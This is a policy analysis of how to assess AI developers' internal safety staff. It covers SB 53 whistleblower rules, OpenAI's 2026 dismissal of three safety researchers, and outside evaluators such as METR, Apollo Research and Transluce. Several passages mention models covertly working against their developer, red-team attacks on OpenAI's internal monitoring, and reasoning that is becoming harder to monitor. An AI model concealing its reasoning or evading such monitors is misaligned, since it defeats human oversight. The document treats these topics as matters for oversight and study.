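| Did the officer otherwise act in good faith to affect the conduct? | Other attempts to reduce the risk, such as proposing a smaller release |
| Did the officer act reasonably, although the violation still happened? | What a capable lead at another developer would have done |

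OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The managers who controlled the computing power should answer for any research that the shortage prevented. But a shortage would not excuse a safety lead who declared a model safe without testing it, because she could have reported in writing that she was unable to test it.

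The NSCP's questions would be too generous as a score. Almost any executive has had the opportunity to review the policies, so almost any officer could get at least one "yes". The last question is close to "Does the officer deserve to be cleared?" The society also represents the people whom the questions protect. In its surveys, 70 per cent of compliance professionals thought the function at their firm had too few resources, and 20 per cent said they had too little authority to develop and enforce policies, though their employers might have answered differently.

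The questions work better as a list of evidence to collect. Rubin and Pollet (2022), in *Recent SEC Charges Suggest CCOs Have Target on Their Backs*, applied an earlier version of them to the case of Jeffrey Kirkpatrick, the compliance officer who responded weakly to a year of warnings. In its order, the SEC called him responsible for administering the compliance programme, but it never established that he had the authority to make the representative submit the missing form. Peirce inferred his authority from his position as a principal of the firm, but Rubin and Pollet found that he was only a minority owner.

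The order also left out whether Kirkpatrick had told the firm's management about the problem. Rubin helped write the NSCP framework, so he is hardly neutral, but the omission matters because readers cannot rule out that Kirkpatrick reported the problem and his superiors overruled him.

### When there may be no safety team

A company can also take away safety staff's means of oversight by closing their team. The Verge reported in February 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dissolved its safety team. Musk replied, in substance, that safety was everyone's job there.

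If the report was right, an assessor may have no safety staff to judge and would instead have to question the executives who closed the team and the directors who let them. The company still has legal duties without the team. For example, SB 53 still requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it.

An assessor can check Musk's reply by asking who tested whether xAI's most recent release would help someone make biological weapons, who read the results and who could have delayed the launch. If the company can name someone for each role and produce the records, it still has a safety function, though perhaps not an independent one. It probably has no safety function if every answer is "the whole team".

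### What staff owe after management overrules them

The head of evaluations in the earlier example warned the safety committee that a 50-question test could not rule out a dangerous ability. The committee launches the model on Thursday anyway, without extra safeguards. Her advice was competent, but she still has some duties.

A safety employee who is overruled should make a written record, on the same day if she can. A page is enough to cover what she found, how uncertain it was, what she recommended, who decided otherwise and what reasons they gave. She should send it to the people who made the decision so that they can correct anything she has misunderstood, and because a note she keeps private protects her but doesn't help the company or the public.

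She should also escalate if the decision-makers lacked the authority to accept the risk, misunderstood it or broke the framework. The framework requires safeguards at 60 per cent, and the score might be above that, so the board's safety committee ought to know before Thursday. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require a head of audit to take an unacceptable risk to the board if management won't resolve it, but do not make the head of audit responsible for resolving it. If the board understands her warning and accepts the risk, she need not keep fighting, and the board is answerable for the launch.

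She should refuse to sign anything she believes is false or misleading. If the release form reads "biology tests passed", she can decline, or change it to "biology tests inconclusive; committee approved release on Wednesday" and sign that. If the release procedure requires her signature, an executive then has to overrule her openly. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false form could put the company in breach if the claim reaches the public.

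Reporting outside the company is a more serious step than reporting within it. A safety employee has good grounds for it if the possible harm is grave, she has solid evidence, and the people inside who could stop the harm have refused or are themselves the problem. If the harm is imminent, she need not wait for every internal process to finish. But an outside report can end somebody's career and disclose information useful to an attacker, so an assessor should rarely mark staff down for going no further than the board. Failing to tell the board when they could easily have reached it is much harder to excuse.

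She does not have to resign. If she leaves, the next launch loses the person most likely to object to it.

### What SB 53 protects, and what it leaves out

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent these employees from making certain reports, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

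The protection covers reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but withhold each report from anyone accused of wrongdoing in it.

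An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden helps employees a good deal, because companies can nearly always cite some broken rule.

The law has several gaps:

- A product engineer who happens to discover a danger may not count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking by other employees, but a dangerous model may break no law.
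- The danger must reach the Act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. A worry that next year's models will be harder to monitor may be too general.
- The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.
- Anonymity is worth little if only four people could have seen the test result.
- Monthly updates and quarterly reports are far too slow for a launch on Thursday.

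If safety is everyone's job at a company, as Musk claimed of xAI, every employee there could argue that they are covered, though the company's lawyers might dispute this.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which was investigating from outside. It describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

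The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three researchers had argued inside OpenAI against new model designs that would be harder for humans to understand or control. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the breach.

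OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

**OpenAI says** the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the researchers' public letter (statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and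 said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and generally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that it punished them for doing their jobs or for speaking up. OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

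Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He told the Journal that he had talked to Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack, and that disappearing messages are a common security precaution in Silicon Valley.

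Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. In their letter, the researchers said he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also described the outside contact as coordinated with board members and top executives, as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

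Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against Wang unclear.

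Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

### What would decide between the accounts

Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job included talking to METR, but that does not prove that he used an approved channel. OpenAI may have found a real breach and still have punished it more harshly because the researchers had become inconvenient. The three cases may also differ in merit, so an assessor should judge each separately.

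The disappearing messages are only weak evidence that the researchers leaked, because a careful researcher with nothing to hide would want them too. They also destroyed evidence that might have cleared or incriminated the researchers.

OpenAI has not made public what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or who decided to dismiss them. The most useful evidence would be in documents from before 1 October.

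| Evidence | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy on outside contact, with its dates | It clearly banned what they did, and they had seen it | It was vague, or OpenAI tightened it afterwards |
| Permissions from managers and directors | The researchers went beyond them | They covered the material and the channel |
| Surviving messages and documents | They contain company secrets | They contain only cleared material |
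| Access logs and Wang's request to the IT team | She opened the inbox many times after she no longer needed it | She opened one message and reported it within minutes |
| The investigators' report and its drafts | They established a breach before anyone discussed penalties | Someone proposed dismissal first, or cited the researchers' criticism |
| Treatment of other staff | OpenAI dismissed people on other teams for similar breaches | Others did the same and kept their jobs |

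The last row may be the most revealing. The Journal reported that OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, an assessor should find out how their cases differed.

Earlier dismissals only weakly support either side. OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner has said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Unexplained dismissals like these could mean that OpenAI uses leak investigations to remove critics, or that safety researchers break the rules more often because they talk to outsiders more than most staff do.

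METR and Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of recipients, so the Act would probably protect the three researchers' contact with either only if it was part of some other protected report. Their warnings to OpenAI's own executives are more likely to be protected, if they described a specific enough danger. The outcome of a lawsuit could depend largely on whether those internal warnings contributed to the dismissals.

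Even a proven breach of confidentiality would not show that the researchers had neglected their oversight duty. A safety researcher can look for risks diligently, report them to the right people and also send a document she should have kept private. An assessor should record findings on confidentiality and oversight separately.

### The responses after the dismissals

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. OpenAI's public replies in October came from its research leaders and spokespeople, not from the board. The Safety and Security Committee's chair could have asked to see the investigators' evidence without publishing any of it, so an assessor should find out whether and when he did.

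Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats also wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked the company to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

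The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The agreements are some evidence that OpenAI did not want to shut outsiders out, but they do not explain why it dismissed the three people.

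*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) treats the case as proof that self-policing is dangerous. The public evidence does not prove that OpenAI retaliated, but it supports a narrower version of this argument, because OpenAI could have issued exactly the same statements if it had.

### How a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI was entirely right, and all three researchers had broken a clear and sensible rule, their colleagues would still have seen the company dismiss three outspoken critics without explaining why. Employees who don't know the reason have to guess whether the same thing could happen to them.

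A small change in an employee's estimate of the risk of dismissal can affect whether she raises a concern. Suppose she would lose $2 million in pay and shares if the company dismissed her. If she thinks that raising a concern carries a 1 per cent risk of dismissal, the expected cost to her is $20,000. If colleagues' dismissals lead her to think the risk is 5 per cent, the expected cost rises to $100,000. She might still report a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but she may keep a vague doubt about a test to herself, and such doubts are often the only early warning a company gets.

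Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, and frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm or contradict him in public. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have expressed support for open discussion whether or not it meant it. He suggested that clear rules on working with outside safety groups, which the researchers' letter had requested, would be an early test.

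### How to test for a chilling effect

Comparing the number of reports before and after a dismissal is a poor way to tell whether it has made staff afraid to speak up. Reports may fall for other reasons, and they may rise because a public scandal has made everyone more alert, even while staff hold back their most awkward concerns.

A better starting point is problems that an automatic system recorded whether or not anybody reported them. Suppose the logs contain 40 serious anomalies that safety staff saw in the three months before the dismissals, of which they escalated 30, and another 40 from the three months afterwards, of which they escalated 18. The escalation rate has fallen from 75 to 45 per cent, and chance alone would produce a drop that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The assessor would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new rule on which alerts to escalate or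 the loss of the three people who used to escalate the most.

An anonymous survey can uncover concerns that were never logged, but employees who have just seen investigators inspect their colleagues' phones may not believe that it is anonymous. Survey researchers address this with a method called randomised response. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering the question "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself since 1 October?" Anyone who gets heads answers "yes" regardless of the truth, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly, so a "yes" does not prove that the employee who gave it kept a concern to themselves.

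If 120 of 200 employees answer "yes", about 100 of those answers are due to the coin. The other 20 came from the 100 or so people who got tails, so roughly 20 per cent of staff have probably withheld a concern. The coin adds so much noise that the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so this method can detect only a serious problem. The assessor should ask the same question about the months before the dismissals, since some people were probably keeping quiet already.

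The assessor can also look at how staff report concerns. A shift from signed reports to anonymous ones suggests fear even if the total stays the same. So does a fall in the number of safety staff willing to talk to an outside evaluator without a manager present. If several of these measures worsen together, management has a problem to fix even if every dismissal was justified. It could start by showing the evidence to a board committee that staff trust, and by writing down exactly what staff may say to outsiders.

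## Who can make the assessment, and what must they be shown?

How much an assessor can say about internal safety staff depends largely on what the developer shows them. Comparing escalation rates requires the developer's logs, and interviewing frightened employees requires access to its staff. Most outsiders have neither. The table lists the possible assessors from least to most access.

| Assessor | What they see | What they can conclude about the staff | What they usually cannot learn |
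|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of published documents | Safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards | What the company says its staff must do | Whether anybody does it |
| Outside tester | The model, sometimes before release | Whether the staff's test results hold up | What the staff did with the results |
| Reviewer of a risk report | The full report, some internal documents, answers to questions | Whether the staff's reasoning supports their conclusion | What the staff left out of the report |
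| Short-term visitor | Selected systems, records and people, for days or weeks | Whether one control worked, or how one incident unfolded | Anything outside the agreed scope and dates |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and daily work, for months | Whether staff did their job over time, and how managers answered them | Whatever the contract excludes |
| Court, or regulator with similar powers | Documents and testimony that the company would rather keep private | Who knew what, and when | Anything soon enough to stop a launch |

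A board, or an internal auditor who reports to it, can see more than most of these people can. But outsiders then have to decide whether to trust the board.

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models. Such tests can expose careless internal evaluators, but cannot show whether a good evaluator's warning reached anyone.

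Reviewers of risk reports see somewhat more. METR could closely question the argument in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, but it worked mostly from material that Anthropic had selected.

### What published documents can show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a percentage score for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, along with the passages and reasoning behind it, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

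Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined score was 75. Developers could probably close much of that gap without new research, since companies in other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team.

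The twelve companies' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say, or a veto, on important matters such as pausing development.

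A zero means the framework does not describe the arrangement, but the company may still have it. OpenAI is not among the four companies that scored points for a risk officer, yet in December 2025 it was recruiting a head of preparedness with several of that officer's duties. A company could also score well by describing a risk officer in its framework and then leaving the post empty. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of them, and a different benchmark might rank the companies differently.

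The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), covers more subjects in less depth, with 33 indicators in six domains. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The index draws partly on a questionnaire completed by the companies. One question was whether a company had commissioned outside tests of a particular model before releasing it. OpenAI replied that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. An outsider could confirm this with the testers, but that would show how OpenAI tested a model, not how well its own evaluators responded to the testers' findings.

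Both ratings therefore measure promises and disclosures more than performance. They are most useful for noticing when a company starts to ask less of its staff. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments over time without clearly justifying the change. If a new version of a framework makes a previously required test optional for evaluators, a reader can see the change from the two documents alone and ask who wanted it.

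### Assurance levels and the records an assessor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much deeper examination, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims and would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. Their access would cover model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

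They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At **AAL-1**, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. They recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
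- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** would require the auditor to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor today can therefore find good evidence that staff did their job, but cannot rule out that a determined company fabricated the evidence or hid something important. Outsiders learn very little from a company's announcement that it has "passed an audit" unless the announcement gives the level.

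Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding remains valid. A favourable judgement of an evaluation team should lapse if its head leaves or the company halves the team's budget. Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and might gain work if auditing expands, though not every author endorses every proposal.

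An assessor who wants to judge the staff rather than the model needs at least:

- deployment and access logs kept outside the safety team;
- the staff's warnings and requests, with their dates and the replies;
- the papers that decision-makers had in front of them before each release;
- private conversations with employees whom the assessor has chosen;
- the right to publish findings about conduct, or at least to say that the developer removed some.

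Access to the model matters less than it seems. An assessor could establish, without running the model, that a head of evaluations failed to pass on a warning.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. Reuters reported that their access roughly matched that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

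Embedding an evaluator offers a better chance of judging internal safety staff than the other arrangements described so far. The evaluator might see a tester ask for two more days and hear the manager's answer that afternoon, before anybody knows how the model will turn out. Notes made then would be free of hindsight. But staff may behave better while someone is watching, and an evaluator who works alongside them for a year may come to like them too much to criticise them. Bank regulators rotate their resident examiners partly for this second reason.

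Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can also require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Excluding customer data hardly affects a judgement of the staff, but excluding legally privileged material and model architecture could matter a great deal. Companies often have lawyers investigate employees' conduct, and the results may then be privileged, so METR might be unable to read the best account of who ignored a warning. Architecture matters if a safety researcher objects that a new model design will be harder to monitor, as the three dismissed OpenAI researchers did. METR might see the objection and the reply but be unable to tell which was right.

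Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio found that Anthropic's biology evaluators had been careless, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish that finding. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

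As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that it reserved approval rights only for evaluators new to working with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

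### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

In a shorter arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research attack its internal monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the premises.

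The evaluators wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public therefore learned that a control was weak, but not which staff had designed it or whether any of them had already known about the weakness.

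On 14 October, METR asked developers to meet several conditions in later assessments: allowing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. The interviews matter most for judging staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as also writing that month that independent researchers studying unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. After the Hugging Face breach, METR had called on developers to keep systematic logs of such incidents and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

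OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fall well short of METR's conditions. They cover four assessors:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for the results of its actions. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of its monitoring.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether safeguards would detect it.
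- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would have come closest to judging the staff directly. Transluce's work could provide indirect evidence, since poor evaluations would reflect badly on the people who designed them. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out an eight-week assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions, so Transluce could learn whether OpenAI acts on its evaluators' findings.

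The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; others only after telling OpenAI |
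| Publication | METR's own assessments, without a veto | A broad summary | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI could redact; evaluators could not disclose it independently | OpenAI can request them for confidential information; Apollo can explain their effect |

The rules on Apollo's contact with employees are the most troubling part of these terms. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore could not complain about a manager without the company first learning of the contact. Few are likely to complain under that rule a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that partly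 concerned contact with outsiders.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is partly reasonable, since one employee's recollection may be wrong. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a test from five days to one to meet a launch date. Apollo could confirm that from the schedule. But if a manager had told her in person to stop raising the subject, there might be no record. If OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

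Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Those messages might be more useful for judging staff than any number of polished documents. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

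### Who chooses, pays and can remove the assessor?

The best evidence on these questions comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 industrial plants, which they selected at random. The experiment ran for two years and changed several things at once:

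- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant;
- independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

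The experiment shows that changing auditors' incentives can change both what they report and how companies behave. It cannot show which of the changes to incentives mattered most, because they were all introduced together. The approach is also harder to apply to AI, because a technician can check an auditor's report by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument measures whether a safety team responded competently to a warning. A second assessor could still repeat a random fifth of the file checks and interviews. Assigning assessors at random would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work, but a regulator or industry fund could at least choose them from a shared list and pay them.

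The developer currently chooses the assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of the assessors' teams. Money is less of a problem for METR than it was for the Gujarat auditors. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Goodfire's position is more awkward because it works mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

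An assessor who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually frank about this. Until it approved the use of its information, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omitted claims may have been weak. But an unflattering detail about how a team behaved could easily be central to judging the staff even if it is marginal to assessing the risk from a model.

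A developer that cannot veto an embedded evaluator's report might still be able to end the arrangement after an embarrassing one. Anyone relying on the evaluator should therefore check the contract's length, notice period and renewal terms. A fixed two-year term that the developer could end early only for a security breach would protect the evaluator better than a promise of editorial independence.

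The companies reply that they have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an evaluator might carry valuable secrets to a rival. Reuters reported discussions about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also make the safety staff's competence harder to judge, because an assessor needs to know the way capable staff at other companies do the same job.

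Reviewers chosen by a developer have still criticised it. In May, for example, METR concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. This is evidence of METR's independence, but it is weak evidence about organisations that developers have not chosen, or about less established ones that need the work. A developer's influence can also be subtle. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face breach, although the investigators said the main conclusions stayed the same. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access and protection for assessors against retaliation by the companies.

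### Can six people cover a large developer?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas six researchers with employee-level access must deal with a large volume of documents and design their own tests. Bank examiners also have legal powers, and the bank does not choose them.

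The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports his point about volume. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Hiring more people is also difficult. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to find enough researchers despite its funding.

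Whether six people are enough depends on what they are asked to assess. A random sample of about 29 required reviews is enough to catch staff who skip one in ten, even at a company with 50,000 of them. If each takes four hours to check, one person can finish in about three weeks. Six people could test a dozen controls like this one in a couple of months.

The team would do much worse at finding one buried warning. If the developer made 5,000 safety decisions in a year and the team checked 300 at random, it would have a 6 per cent chance of checking any particular one. Doubling the team would raise that to 12 per cent. An employee who privately told the team where to look would help far more than six extra researchers. A developer that gives a small team free contact with its staff may therefore be allowing more scrutiny than one that gives a large team a list of approved interviewees.

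### What the law can compel

Most of these arrangements exist because developers agreed to them. The table shows how far public rules go towards examining internal staff.

| Measure | Who picks the assessor | Does it reach the conduct of staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Yes, in part, through an audit of internal controls |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an assessor | Only if the standard used for an audit covers it |
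| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Indirectly, through documents and questions about procedures |
| White House accord | The developer | Possibly, but the accord does not say how |
| Lawsuit by a state attorney general | The state's lawyers question witnesses themselves | Yes, if it is relevant to the case |

The Illinois audits, due to begin in 2028, come closest to assessing safety staff because they cover the people in charge of internal controls. A thorough auditor would find out whether a safety officer had real authority. But the developer hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, and the auditor might check only whether a control exists, not how a particular person handled a warning.

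California's two measures are about creating a market for assessors, and SB 813 does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, provides for a public registry where auditors enrol and people can report misconduct by auditors. The registry could help outsiders learn whether an auditor has a history of complaints, but it does not give anyone access to a developer's records.

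The European Commission has much stronger powers over models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may question the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing employees, so the Commission would probably have to judge the safety staff from documents and what the company told it.

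Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but according to RBC-Ukraine it gives no clear instructions on how to carry out the assessments. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A signatory can apparently count assessments of its models and monitoring towards that commitment without letting anyone examine how its staff and executives behaved.

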